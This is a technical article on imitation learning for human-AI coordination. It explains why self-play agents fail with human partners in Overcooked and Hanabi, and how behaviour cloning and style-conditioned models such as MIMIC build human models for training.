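# Imitation learning for human-AI coordination

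## Why agents trained together fail with people

Imitation learning for human-AI coordination is a set of methods for building AI systems that share a task with people. Researchers record people doing the task, train a program to predict what a person will do next, and then train the AI system with that program in the human's role. The methods apply to robots and to cars in traffic, but most experiments use games, which take little computing power and have scores that measure performance.

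A simpler method, which needs no recordings of human play, is to have a program practise with copies of itself. Programs trained this way have beaten the best human players at chess, Go and poker. When the copies are trained as a team, they usually work together very well, but they often do badly once a human replaces one of them.

### A shared kitchen

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) turned the video game Overcooked into a test of teamwork that much later research has used. Two cooks share a small kitchen drawn on a grid. At every timestep, each cook takes one of six actions: move up, down, left or right, stay put, or "interact" with the object in front of them, for example by putting an onion in a pot. Three onions make a soup, which cooks for 20 timesteps. A cook then has to put the soup in a dish and carry it to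 the serving area, which earns both cooks a reward of 20. Episodes in the paper's tests lasted 400 timesteps, and a score of 200 means the pair delivered ten soups in that time.

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and the *return* is the total reward the team earns in one episode. J(π₁, π₂) is the average return when the first cook follows policy π₁ and the second follows π₂. In *self-play*, the training algorithm adjusts both cooks' policies to maximize J(π₁, π₂). A *best response* to a fixed partner policy h is the policy π that maximizes J(π, h).

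The best joint plan and the best response to a particular person can require different moves in the same kitchen. Suppose one pot holds a finished soup, another still needs an onion, and the human is better placed to reach the onions. In the best joint plan, the human fetches the onion while the AI agent serves the soup. But if the human has already set off for a dish, an agent whose policy assumes the best joint plan also goes for a dish, and nobody fills the pot. The agent's best response is probably to fetch the onion and let the human serve the soup.

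A *convention* is a shared habit that settles a choice the rules leave open, or that gives an action a meaning. For example, two cooks circling a central counter will keep out of each other's way if they both go clockwise or both go anticlockwise, and the rules don't favour either direction.

Carroll and colleagues designed five kitchens, now the standard ones, and they ask for different things:

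- **Cramped Room** is a tight shared space where the cooks easily collide.
- **Asymmetric Advantages** gives each cook a better position for some jobs than for others, so the team does best when each takes the jobs that suit their side.
- **Coordination Ring** makes the cooks travel between opposite corners of a loop without blocking each other.
- **Forced Coordination** leaves neither cook able to serve a soup alone. Collisions stop mattering, and the pair needs a joint plan.
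- **Counter Circuit** is a longer loop, where passing onions across the middle counter beats carrying them round.

### The same mistake in two games

Carroll and colleagues use two very small games to explain why agents trained together fail with people. In both, the AI chooses left or right, and then the human chooses left or right.

In the first game, which is competitive, the AI tries to get a high score and the human tries to keep it low. The AI goes right because it expects the human's best reply to leave it with 3, more than it would get by going left against good play. The human then picks the wrong branch, and the AI gets 7.

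In the second game, both players receive the same reward. The highest reward on the tree is 8, which they get if the AI goes left and the human then goes right. The AI goes left because it assumes the human will play perfectly. But the human makes a mistake, as in the first game, and goes left, so both get 1, the worst result on the tree.

The first result holds well beyond the toy example. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, let u(π, h) be the AI's average reward when it plays π against an opponent who plays h. A minimax policy π* maximizes the AI's average reward against the worst-case opponent, and that maximum is the value of the game, v. Any human opponent plays some h, so u(π*, h) ≥ v however oddly the human plays. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022)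 explains that sound self-play algorithms converge to such a policy in these games. This is why a program can face its first human opponent without having trained on human games.

In a two-player zero-sum game, players can mix parts of different equilibria without lowering their payoffs. Cooperative games offer no such guarantee. MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, give a very simple example. Two players each pick *a* or *b*, and both get 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Suppose one self-play run settles on *a* and another on *b*. Both runs have found a perfect solution, but if a player from one is paired with a player from the other, both get 0.

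More computing power doesn't help, because nothing is wrong with either solution. Bakhtin and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns a cooperative talking game purely from self-play, which would almost certainly not speak English. They also describe something close to a controlled comparison using DORA, an earlier self-play program. DORA reached superhuman strength in a two-player zero-sum version of the board game Diplomacy, but it played poorly with anyone other than itself in the full game, where seven players compete but also have to support one another's moves.

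The guarantee for competitive games holds only for the exact minimax policy, which a large neural network can only approximate. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents that beat the superhuman Go program KataGo in more than 97% of games by luring it into blunders, and human experts could learn the strategy. Finding that weakness took a deliberate search, but in a cooperative game an ordinary teammate can make the agent fail by walking round the counter the other way.

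### Hanabi and private codes

Hanabi, the other main test game, is a card game in which success depends mostly on conventions. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) proposed it as a benchmark in *The Hanabi Challenge*. Two to five players hold their cards facing outwards, so each sees every hand except their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, each with three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5.

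On each turn a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a number and points out every matching card in one teammate's hand. The team starts with eight hint tokens, uses one for each hint, and gets one back for each discard and each completed stack. If a player plays a card that doesn't fit, the team loses one of its three lives, and the game ends when it has none left. Otherwise the team scores a point for every card on the stacks, up to 25. Under the published rules a team that loses all three lives scores zero, but some studies let it keep its points, so Hanabi scores from different papers aren't always comparable.

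A team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to spell out the colour and number of all 25 cards it needs. Players therefore read extra meaning into hints. Even beginners assume that a teammate who points at a card probably means "play this". Agents trained through self-play also give hints extra meanings, but not ones a person would guess. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes one agent that used a colour hint to tell its partner to discard the first card, while an agent from another training run took the same hint as an instruction to play the second card.

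Researchers measure how well agents coordinate with unfamiliar partners by *cross-play*, which pairs policies from separate training runs. Hu and colleagues' self-play agents averaged 23.97 points with their own training partners and 2.52 in cross-play. When 20 members of a board game club played with a strong self-play agent, the pairs averaged 9.15 under lenient scoring. Under the published rules, 17 of the 20 games would have scored zero because the players lost all their lives. The same people averaged 15.75 with an agent trained by other-play, a variant of self-play that shuffles the colours during training so that the two sides cannot agree on a private meaning for any one colour.

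### Clashing habits or unfamiliar situations

In Overcooked, unfamiliar situations are often a bigger reason than private codes for agents' failures with new partners. A new partner brings about situations that the agent never met in training, and the agent has no sensible behaviour for them. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) separates this problem from a clash of conventions and illustrates it with a guessing game. One player sees a cat or a dog and presses any of several buttons. Each press lights a numbered bulb, and whether the number is odd or even always reveals the animal. The second player needs only the odd-even rule, not an agreement with the first. Self-play agents still fail with new partners because they have learned only about the few bulbs their own partner happened to light.

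Gessler and colleagues wanted to find out how much of the Overcooked failure is of this kind. They trained ten agents per kitchen by ordinary self-play, and ten more whose episodes began from a wide range of situations, collected by pairing the agents with one another. No agent trained with a policy from another run, so agents from different runs had no chance to develop shared conventions.

| Kitchen | Self-play agents, with themselves | Self-play agents, cross-play | Varied starts, cross-play |
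|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 140 |

In three kitchens, training agents from varied starting situations recovers most of the score lost in cross-play. Gessler and colleagues conclude that standard Overcooked mainly tests how many situations an agent has seen. That explanation seems right for Forced Coordination but less complete for Coordination Ring, where agents trained this way score 269 when paired with themselves and 71 points less when paired with each other. The starting situations also came from the same pairings that were later tested, an advantage nobody has when the partner is a person.

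Real clashes appear when one cook knows something the other doesn't. Gessler and colleagues built new kitchens in which only one cook can see which recipe the customer wants. In the simplest kitchen, self-play agents scored 154 with themselves and −55 in cross-play, where they were paired with agents from another training run (wrong dishes lose points). Training from varied starts raised the cross-play score only to −17. The agents had learned to signal the recipe, for instance by leaving an ingredient on the middle counter, and agents from another run could not interpret the signal.

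A good cross-play score is weak evidence that an agent will work well with people, though. The table shows almost no loss in the first two kitchens. Yet when Gessler and colleagues tried the publicly available agents in Cramped Room and left plates on several counters, the agents stood in corners or kept picking up and putting down the same onion. In Asymmetric Advantages, Carroll and colleagues saw self-play agents wait beside the top pot while the human filled the bottom one. The agents from separate runs had probably all learned much the same routine, which the humans didn't follow. Similarly, in Hanabi, the agent that averaged 9.15 with the club members had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random training seed.

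### Zero-shot coordination and ad hoc teamwork

Hu and colleagues introduced the term *zero-shot coordination* for a fairly narrow problem. Several designers agree on a learning algorithm, each uses it to train an agent separately, and the agents then meet with no chance to practise. *Ad hoc teamwork* is the older and wider problem. Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022) define it in *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* as a problem in which an agent joins teammates with whom it has arranged nothing beforehand and whose behaviour it cannot reprogram. The agent can assume only that they share the goal and can contribute to it. They treat zero-shot coordination as a special case of ad hoc teamwork.

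An agent's best strategy can depend on whether its designers also choose how its partners are trained. Hu and colleagues describe a game with ten levers. Two players who pull the same lever get 1 point, except that one lever is worth only 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine better levers, and two separate runs agree about one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. Designers who can choose the algorithm for both players should choose one that picks the 0.9 lever, since it is the only one that stands out. But an agent that has to join a group of existing self-play agents scores nothing with that lever, because none of them pulls it. It can only guess among the other nine, as Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) observe in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*.

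People are ad hoc teammates in this sense, since no designer chose how they learn. But recent papers such as *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) use "zero-shot coordination" more loosely, to mean working with any new partner, including humans.

Agents can also adopt conflicting conventions without any self-play. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) had large language models play a game in which one player sees a cat or a dog and signals which it is with a light. The other player guesses the animal, and the pair gains 10 points for a right guess or loses 10 for a wrong one. The first player can instead reveal the animal for a 5-point deduction, which guarantees the pair a net 5 points. Gemini 3 Pro used "light on" for cat, but GPT-5.2 read it as dog, and each model's written reasoning presented its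 own interpretation as the usual one. Newer models are not reliably better, since GPT-5.6 Sol revealed the animal far less often than GPT-5.2.

### Copying a person to replace them, or to train their teammate

One way to address this is to learn how people actually behave. If the agent had an accurate model of its human partner, it would only need to compute a best response to that model. Imitation learning can be used to build the model, which is an unusual use of the technique.

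Coordination research mostly uses imitation learning to build a *human model*, which acts as the agent's partner during training and is not itself deployed. This model should reproduce people's mistakes, whereas a program that learns to drive from recordings of a driver would be better without them. Carroll and colleagues built one agent that planned as if its partner moved optimally, and much of its lost score seemed to come from people being slower than that. Training with a human model that moved like an expert would have led the agent to the same false assumption about people's speed.

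A copy can also serve as a *human proxy*, a stand-in for people at test time. Researchers fit it to separate recordings and keep it out of the agent's training, so that the agent can't score well just by learning the quirks of one particular model. Carroll and colleagues used copies in all these roles, including as the finished agent, which let them compare an agent that imitates people with one that learned to work with an imitation.

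A copy used to train a teammate also has to react to an agent that may do things no person in the recordings ever did, since the recordings usually show people playing with other people. A copy that only replaces a person may not have this problem.

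## Learning a model of human play by cloning

The usual way to build a human model is *behaviour cloning*, which treats imitation as an ordinary problem of predicting a person's next action. The program needs no reward and doesn't have to play the game while it learns. The resulting policy is called a *clone*.

### From recordings to a policy

Researchers first record pairs of people playing together. Each recording contains the situation and both players' actions at every timestep. The researchers then split it into two single-player recordings, each with the same situations but only one player's actions. This doubles the number of examples, and the clone only has to predict one player's actions from a situation that includes the teammate.

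Next, they turn each situation into a list of numbers. A neural network takes the list and outputs a probability for every possible action. Training adjusts the network's weights, θ, to make the *cross-entropy loss* as small as possible:

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log π_θ(aᵢ | sᵢ)

Here N is the number of recorded decisions, sᵢ is the situation at decision i, aᵢ is the action the person took, and π_θ(aᵢ | sᵢ) is the probability the network gave to that action.

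Suppose a human player's cook in Overcooked is holding an onion and facing a pot. A half-trained network gives a probability of 0.50 to "interact", 0.20 to "right", 0.10 each to "left" and "stay", and 0.05 each to "up" and "down". If the player chose "interact", the loss for this decision is −ln 0.50 = 0.69. If the player chose "up", it is −ln 0.05 = 3.00. A network that gave all six actions the same probability would have a loss of −ln(1/6) = 1.79 whatever the player chose.

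People don't always do the same thing in the same situation. Suppose they interacted six times out of ten and went right the other four. A network that gives these actions probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 has an average loss of 0.67, the lowest possible. One that gives them 0.99 and 0.01 has a loss of 1.85, because it assigned such a low probability to going right. So with enough data, a clone learns how often people take each action, including their mistakes. This holds only for situations like the recorded ones, and a clone's small errors can take it further from them as an episode goes on.

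### A small clone for Overcooked

Carroll and colleagues recruited players on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and recorded pairs playing in each of the five kitchens for about 1,200 timesteps. They threw out recordings that stopped early and those with very low scores, roughly below what one person could earn alone. The cut-off was 220 in Cramped Room, or 11 soups, and between 150 and 280 in the other kitchens. One person alone can't serve anything in Forced Coordination, so the cut-off of 160 there must rest on some other judgement. They kept between 12 and 17 recordings per kitchen, which is about 18,000 timesteps of joint play, or 36,000 single-player decisions.

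The recordings for each kitchen were split at random into two groups, one for the human model and one for the human proxy. Each clone learned from 85% of its group, around 15,000 decisions from about eight recordings, and was checked on the remaining 15%.

With so little data, the researchers designed the clone's input by hand, describing each situation with 64 numbers. Most give the positions, relative to the player, of the other cook and the nearest onion, dish, soup, dispenser, serving area and pot, with separate entries for empty, partly filled, cooking and ready pots. The rest give the player's own position, the direction the player faces, and whether an empty counter is next to the player. The network has two hidden layers of 64 units, so it has only about 8,700 weights.

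Carroll and colleagues trained five clones on each group, differing only in random seed, and picked one per group by hand. They wanted the proxy to score slightly higher than the training model, since real people would probably score higher than a clone of them. Most clones paired with themselves scored about as well as an average person in Cramped Room, Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring. They did much worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

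The clones also got stuck. Two of them might keep walking into each other, for example. A clone without memory has the same action probabilities for as long as the situation stays the same, so if it gives nearly all the probability to walking forward, it will almost certainly walk forward again. Carroll and colleagues added a rule that makes the clone take a random action when it has been in the same position for three timesteps or more. As far as they could tell, the rule had no other significant effect. It may still interrupt some human-like waiting, because people in Overcooked stand still a lot.

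Researchers still use these recordings and much the same method. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* trains its human proxies, networks with two layers of 64 units, on only 30% of the 2019 recordings. In Forced Coordination, this amounts to three recordings.

### A large clone for Hanabi

In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), Hu, Wu and colleagues had far more data. They acquired about 240,000 two-player Hanabi games, all those people had played on the website BoardGameArena in a certain period, and kept every one. They trained on 235,000 games, used 1,000 to decide when to stop training and held back 4,000 for testing.

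A Hanabi player has to remember what earlier hints revealed, so this clone needs a memory. An LSTM, which carries information forward from turn to turn, processes what both players can see. A second part of the network has no memory and processes the private information, such as the teammate's cards. The network combines the outputs of both parts to predict the move.

The researchers also shuffled the colours to get more training examples from each recorded game. Hanabi's rules treat the five colours alike, so a game is still valid if red and blue swap places throughout. Whenever the training algorithm draws a game, it picks one of the 120 ways to relabel the colours at random and applies it to both the situations and the moves.

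The finished clone's most probable move matched the person's move in 63.63% of test decisions. This is a fairly good result, because a player has up to 20 possible moves and often more than one is reasonable. The clone averaged 19.72 points when paired with itself, higher than the 15.88 average in the games it learned from.

### How a clone can outscore the people it copies

Hu and colleagues attribute the higher score to the clone always choosing its most likely move, rather than sampling moves according to its probabilities.

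Suppose 60% of players make the right move in some position, and the others make various mistakes. A well-trained clone gives the right move a probability of 0.6. If it samples moves from its predicted probabilities, it makes mistakes as often as the players do, but if it always takes the most likely move, it gets this position right every time. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a majority vote among the people in the data. The paper proves, for a simplified setting with single decisions, that a model that perfectly matches the players' average behaviour can't outscore the best of them. A model that takes the most likely action can outscore the best player, provided that the players' mistakes differ enough for the vote to cancel them.

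The researchers also tested the idea in chess. A model trained only on games between players rated up to 1,000 played at a rating of around 1,500 when it almost always chose its likeliest move. A model trained on players rated up to 1,500 didn't surpass them, which the researchers link to a lack of diversity in its data. Choosing the likeliest move repeats any mistake that most players make.

The Hanabi clone probably has a second advantage because its partner is a copy with exactly the same habits, while two people who meet on a website may have different ones.

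Choosing the most likely move does not guarantee good play, even for clones of stronger players. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) cloned players from another website, hanab.live, who follow a documented set of conventions. They trained two clones for the two-player game and two for the three-player game, and all four chose their most likely move when playing with copies of themselves.

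| Recorded players | Games | Players' average score | Clone's accuracy | Clone's score with itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoardGameArena, two players | 240,000 | 15.88 | 64% | 19.7 |
| hanab.live, two players | 101,000 | 23.09 | 67% | 19.0 and 19.6 |
| hanab.live, three players | 47,000 | 22.94 | 51% | 5.2 and 7.3 |

The two-player hanab.live clones predict moves slightly better than the BoardGameArena clone, yet they score about four points less than the people they copy. Nearly all of the gap comes from games in which they lose all three lives and score zero, which happens in 11% of games for one clone and 18% for the other. In their remaining games they average about 22 and 23 points. The recorded players already make few mistakes, so the vote has little to correct, and the clones' own occasional blunders determine their scores. One three-player clone scores zero in about two-thirds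 of its games, and the other in about three-quarters.

The amount of data matters too. When Dizdarević and colleagues trained two-player clones on only 1,000 of the hanab.live games, accuracy fell from 67% to 46%. The small-data clone averaged 2.12 points when paired with test partners built from the full data. Those 1,000 games were between good players and contained far more play than the Overcooked clones had, but they weren't enough to learn Hanabi from scratch.

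### Choices that shape a clone

Always taking the most likely action makes a clone a better player but may make it a worse model of people. An agent that trains with such a clone sees fewer of the mistakes that its real partners will make. In one Overcooked experiment, Carroll and colleagues made the clones always take the most likely action so that a planning program could predict their moves exactly, but the agents and clones often fell into loops that lasted for the rest of the episode. Loops are less of a risk in Hanabi, where hints run out and the deck shrinks, so the same situation can't keep coming back.

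Sampling actions from the clone's predicted probabilities avoids most loops, but it doesn't copy a person faithfully either. If half the recorded cooks go clockwise and half anticlockwise, the clone may switch direction at every step, whereas each real cook would keep to one. Training clones to capture several separate styles is meant to fix this.

Memory could help here, since a clone that remembers its last few steps can carry on in the same direction, but it can also make the clone worse. If a person who is waiting keeps waiting nine times out of ten, a clone that sees its own past actions can be right 90% of the time by repeating the last one, without learning what makes people start moving again. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem and finds that clones given a history repeat actions more than they should. *Keyframe-Focused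 Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) reports that many studies have found that such clones perform worse than clones that see only the present moment. It adds that a clone can learn to repeat actions even if its input doesn't list them, because it can work them out from what it saw. The problem is probably smaller in Hanabi, where a player's last move is less useful for predicting the next one, and a clone needs memory there anyway.

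Hand-made features involve a similar compromise. With them, the clone doesn't have to learn from a few recordings that the distance to the nearest onion matters. But it can't use any information the researchers leave out, and features that work in five kitchens may not work in thousands. The alternative is to give the network the full state of the game, which in Overcooked means a set of grids that mark the position of every object. This keeps all the information but requires more training data.

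Researchers also have to decide whose games to keep. Carroll and colleagues removed the weakest pairs, while Hu and colleagues filtered nothing, though the hanab.live data was in effect already filtered because it comes from a community of committed players. Removing weak games produces a more competent clone, which is useful when there are only 16 recordings and two bad ones could spoil it. But the agent may also have to work with weak players, and a clone trained without their games can't prepare it for them. With enough data, it seems better to keep everyone's games and give the clone each player's skill level as an input.

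### Adversarial imitation and inverse reinforcement learning

Cloning checks a policy only in situations that people reached. Adversarial imitation also checks it in the situations it reaches when it plays by itself. The best-known version, from *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016), trains two networks against each other. The policy plays the game, and a second network, the *discriminator*, learns to tell the policy's situations and actions from the recorded human ones. The policy is trained by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the more human its play looks to the discriminator.

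In effect, the policy tries to match how often people take each action in each situation over a whole episode. *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) gives the quantity to be matched, called the *occupancy measure*:

ρ_π(s, a) = π(a | s) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s | π)

The first factor, the probability of action a in situation s, is what cloning learns. The sum measures how often the policy gets into situation s, with later timesteps counting for less because γ is below 1. A clone that walks into a wall and stays there could have a low cross-entropy loss, since no recording shows a person in that position, but the discriminator would easily classify its behavior as not human.

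The method has its own difficulties. A limited set of recordings leaves out most situations, so a policy that matched the data exactly would have to avoid everything people happened not to do while being recorded. The discriminator has to generalise from few examples, just as a clone does. In a cooperative game, the policy also needs a partner while it practises, and that partner affects which situations the policy reaches.

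In preliminary experiments, Carroll and colleagues found that cloned human models performed better than those trained by adversarial imitation, so they used cloning throughout. They give no scores, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether adversarial imitation would do better with more data or tuning. Cloning is also much simpler, and their aim was to show that even a simple human model helps.

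Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain people's recorded behaviour, then predicts that they will act to earn that reward, perhaps with some random error. If the inferred reward is right, it should carry over to new situations, because someone who wants to deliver soup will still want to in a different kitchen. The method requires an assumption about how people turn their goals into actions. Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*, compared this kind of model with directly learned policies on an autonomous driving task. They included cases where the assumptions are wrong, which they expect will always be true in practice. In Overcooked, the reward is largely known, since both players want to deliver soups, so a human model has to capture how people fall short of doing that perfectly.

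### Starting from competent play

*Optimal Behavior Prior* (Yang, Carroll and Dragan, 2022) builds that idea into cloning. A neural network normally starts with random weights, so before training it predicts roughly random actions. People are usually closer to playing well than to playing at random. The clone therefore has to use its few recordings to learn that onions go in pots before it can learn how people differ from a perfect player.

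Their method first trains an agent by self-play in a wide variety of kitchens, which needs no human data. It then copies the agent's weights into a new network and trains that network on human recordings with the usual cross-entropy loss. They call the starting point an *optimal behaviour prior*. In a second version, they freeze every layer except the last, so training on the recordings can change how the network chooses actions but not how it represents the kitchen.

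Yang and colleagues tested this on small kitchens that a program generated at random from about 10 trillion possible layouts. Features for so many layouts would have been hard to design by hand, so the clones took the full state as input, 910 numbers instead of about 64. The "human" recordings came from a simulated player. It chose the next job and planned a route, then took the first step half the time and waited the other half. One game in each of 40 kitchens gave 32,000 single-player decisions, fewer than Carroll and colleagues had collected for one kitchen. The researchers then paired each clone with itself in five new kitchens, ranging from very easy to very hard.

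The clone that started from random weights scored zero in all five kitchens. It began some of the right jobs but always got stuck before delivering a soup. Both clones with the prior delivered soups and scored much closer to the simulated player. Freezing the early layers helped somewhat in the harder kitchens.

The cross-entropy loss showed no such difference. In the new kitchens it was 1.60 for the clone without the prior, 1.70 with the prior and 1.61 with the prior and frozen layers. Most of the simulated player's actions were waits, and the clone without the prior kept its loss down by predicting waits too often. If 55% of the actions are waits, a rule that ignores the kitchen and assigns a probability of 0.55 to waiting and 0.09 to each of the other actions has a loss of about 1.41. This is lower than the loss of any of the three clones, but a cook who followed the rule would achieve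 almost nothing. Dizdarević and colleagues guarded against this problem in Hanabi by keeping the version of each clone that scored highest when paired with itself, regardless of its loss. Scores can also mislead, since a clone could earn the same points as a person while playing differently.

The prior also improved agents trained with these human models. When paired with the simulated player, agents trained with the prior-based clones scored highest in almost all of the new kitchens, though sometimes by a small margin. An agent trained with the zero-scoring clone did worse than one trained by plain self-play, which uses no human model.

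All the evidence comes from simulation, and the simulated player suits the method. It moves like a competent planner and its main weakness is that it pauses, so a network that already plays well only has to learn to pause. Yang and colleagues report similar results from early experiments with two other simulated players, which also chose poor routes and jobs, but they didn't test the method on recordings of real people. The self-play agent may also pass on its own habits to the clone, such as always using the same pot. The human recordings can correct such a habit only in the situations they cover, and elsewhere the clone would still play like the self-play agent.

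## Human models that preserve individual differences

A clone trained on many people at once can end up resembling none of them. Suppose half the recorded cooks in a ring-shaped kitchen always walk clockwise and the other half always walk anticlockwise. A clone without memory gives each direction a probability of 0.5, which is correct for the group, but it samples a new direction at every step. After the first step, each of the next four has a 1 in 2 chance of matching it, so the clone keeps one direction for five steps only 1 time in 16, whereas every recorded cook does so every time.

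An agent that trains with this clone has a partner that keeps changing direction. The agent may learn to keep its distance, but this training doesn't teach it that a person who has taken three steps clockwise will take a fourth. The problem doesn't show up in the clone's loss, because 0.69 per step is the lowest loss that any policy without memory can reach here.

Carroll and colleagues' clones are slightly less limited than this because their input includes the direction the cook faces. A clone can therefore keep the cook moving in the same direction, but when the cook turns to a pot or a counter, the input no longer shows which way it was moving.

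Averaging does more harm when actions are quantities, such as the speed of a robot's hand. The simplest clones then minimize the squared error between their prediction and the recorded action, and the prediction that does this best is the average of what people did. *Imitating Human Behaviour with Diffusion Models* (Pearce, Rashid and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with an arcade claw machine. If half the players aim at a toy on the left and half at a toy on the right, the clone aims between them and grabs nothing. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from robotics. A robot arm can often reach the same point with its joints bent in different ways, but the average of two such poses may not reach it.

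### A hidden variable for intent or style

The general remedy is to assume that people's actions depend on something the recordings don't show, such as an intention or a personal style. If m stands for this hidden variable, the probability of action a in situation s is

p(a | s) = ∫ p(a | s, m) p(m | s) dm

Here p(m | s) is how likely each style is, and p(a | s, m) is how someone with that style acts. The ring has only two styles, so the integral becomes a sum, and the probability of stepping clockwise is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, the same as the plain clone predicts. The improvement comes from picking m once and keeping it, since a model that picked a new m at every step would change direction as often as the clone.

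The recordings don't include m, so it has to be inferred during training. *Offline Learning of Controllable Diverse Behaviors* (Petitbois, Portelas and colleagues, 2025) simply gives each recording its own list of ten numbers and trains these lists together with the network's weights. Each list comes to hold whatever helps predict the actions in that recording. To generate new behaviour, the program picks one list at random and keeps it for the whole episode.

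One of their tests closely resembles the ring. In 100 recordings of a maze, half the routes go left and half go right, but all pass through the same door in the centre. At the door, a policy without memory has no information about which side it came from. The researchers measured how far each policy's mix of routes differed from the recorded mix, from 0 for a perfect match to 2 for no overlap. Plain cloning scored 1.40 and reached the goal 60% of the time. Those averages would result if three of the five trained clones each took the same route every time and the other two never arrived. With a style list for each recording, the difference fell to 0.04 and the policy always reached the goal. Two policies given the last few steps as input scored 0.10 and 0.14, so a short memory solves most of this problem.

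A style tied to one recording can fail when events differ from that recording. When Petitbois and colleagues slightly varied the starting point in a similar maze with 12 routes, the success rate fell from 100% to 45%. Letting similar recordings share training examples raised the rate to 68%. This weakness probably matters more in a cooperative game, where a new partner makes every episode differ from the recordings.

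### How MIMIC works

*Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (Trivedi, Sharma and Parkes, 2025) uses verbal descriptions of behaviour as the hidden variable. Its system, MIMIC, is inspired by the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that people guide their actions by silently talking to themselves. The researchers don't claim that the descriptions are thoughts the recorded people had.

They first turn each recording into a short animation. They show eight animations at a time to a *vision-language model*, which takes in images and text and writes text. They ask it to write, in the first person, only what distinguishes each animation from the others. For example, it describes one Overcooked player as grabbing onions quickly and putting speed before precision. They mostly used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which cost about $2 for over 400 recordings. A second network, CLIP, converts each description into a list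 of numbers, m. CLIP learned from captioned pictures and gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings.

During play there is no finished recording to describe, so MIMIC needs a way to produce plausible descriptions from recent events. It uses a *conditional variational autoencoder*, a pair of networks that learn together. The encoder compresses a description into a short code, z, and the decoder tries to rebuild the description from the code. Both networks also see images of the last W timesteps, which is the "conditional" part. The encoder outputs a spread of possible codes instead of a single one, and training penalizes it if this spread differs too much from a standard bell curve:

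L = ‖m − m̂‖² + β · KL(q(z | m, images) ‖ N(0, I))

The first term is the error in the rebuilt description, m̂. The second measures how far the encoder's codes, q, are from the bell curve, N(0, I), and β sets the size of this penalty. Because the penalty keeps the codes close to the bell curve, MIMIC can draw random codes from it after training instead of using the encoder. The decoder combines each code with the recent images to produce a new description. Different codes can give different descriptions of the same recent play.

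A policy that uses this kind of autoencoder to compress actions loses the styles if β is too large. Datres and colleagues proved that the code in such a policy carries at most C/β units of information about the action, for some constant C. To keep K equally common styles apart, the code must carry at least ln K units, or 0.69 for the two walking directions. MIMIC's autoencoder compresses descriptions instead of actions, but too large a penalty would probably make its descriptions more alike in the same way.

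The third part is a *diffusion policy*, which chooses the actions. During training, the program takes a recorded action a and mixes it with random noise ε:

a_τ = √ᾱ_τ · a + √(1 − ᾱ_τ) · ε

The noise level τ runs from almost no noise, where ᾱ_τ is close to 1, to almost pure noise, where ᾱ_τ is close to 0. A network takes the noisy action, the noise level, the situation and the description as input, and learns to predict the noise ε. To choose an action, the policy starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes some of the predicted noise.

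This avoids the claw machine's averaging problem, even though the network still minimizes a squared error. At first, the noisy point could have come from either toy, so the prediction pulls it towards the middle. Once the point happens to be nearer to one toy, that toy is the more likely source, so the prediction pulls the point towards it. Different starting noise therefore leads to different toys. But a diffusion policy without memory starts from new noise at every timestep, so it could still keep changing direction in the ring. In MIMIC, the description is meant to keep the behaviour consistent.

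A new description replaces the old one every W steps. The best W was 100 in Cramped Room, 50 in Coordination Ring, and 200 in Asymmetric Advantages. In the best Cramped Room setting, the cook also acted without a description for the first 10 steps. If W is too short, the cook keeps changing its plan, and if it is too long, the cook can't correct itself when play becomes unlike anything in the recordings.

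### Results on robot tasks

Trivedi and colleagues tested MIMIC on simulated robot tasks from Jia, Blessing and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Diverse Behaviors*. In Aligning, a robot arm pushes a hollow box into position, either from inside or from outside, and the recordings contain 500 examples of each. In Sorting, it puts red and blue blocks into matching boxes, and in Stacking it piles up blocks. Jia and colleagues measure variety by *behaviour entropy*:

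H = −Σ p_b log_K p_b

Here K is the number of ways to do the task, and p_b is the fraction of the time the policy uses way b. The entropy is 0 if the policy always uses the same way and 1 if it uses every way equally often. With two ways, a 90–10 split has an entropy of 0.47.

The table compares the success rate and entropy of MIMIC with those of the same diffusion policy without descriptions. Trivedi and colleagues report two versions of MIMIC, one with the settings that gave the highest success rate and one with the settings that gave the highest entropy.

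| Task | Without descriptions | MIMIC, best success | MIMIC, best entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligning | 66%, 0.47 | 80%, 0.42 | 72%, 0.61 |
| Aligning, from camera images | 18%, 0.09 | 22%, 0.08 | 21%, 0.15 |
| Sorting, from camera images | 80%, 0.36 | 84%, 0.37 | 81%, 0.45 |
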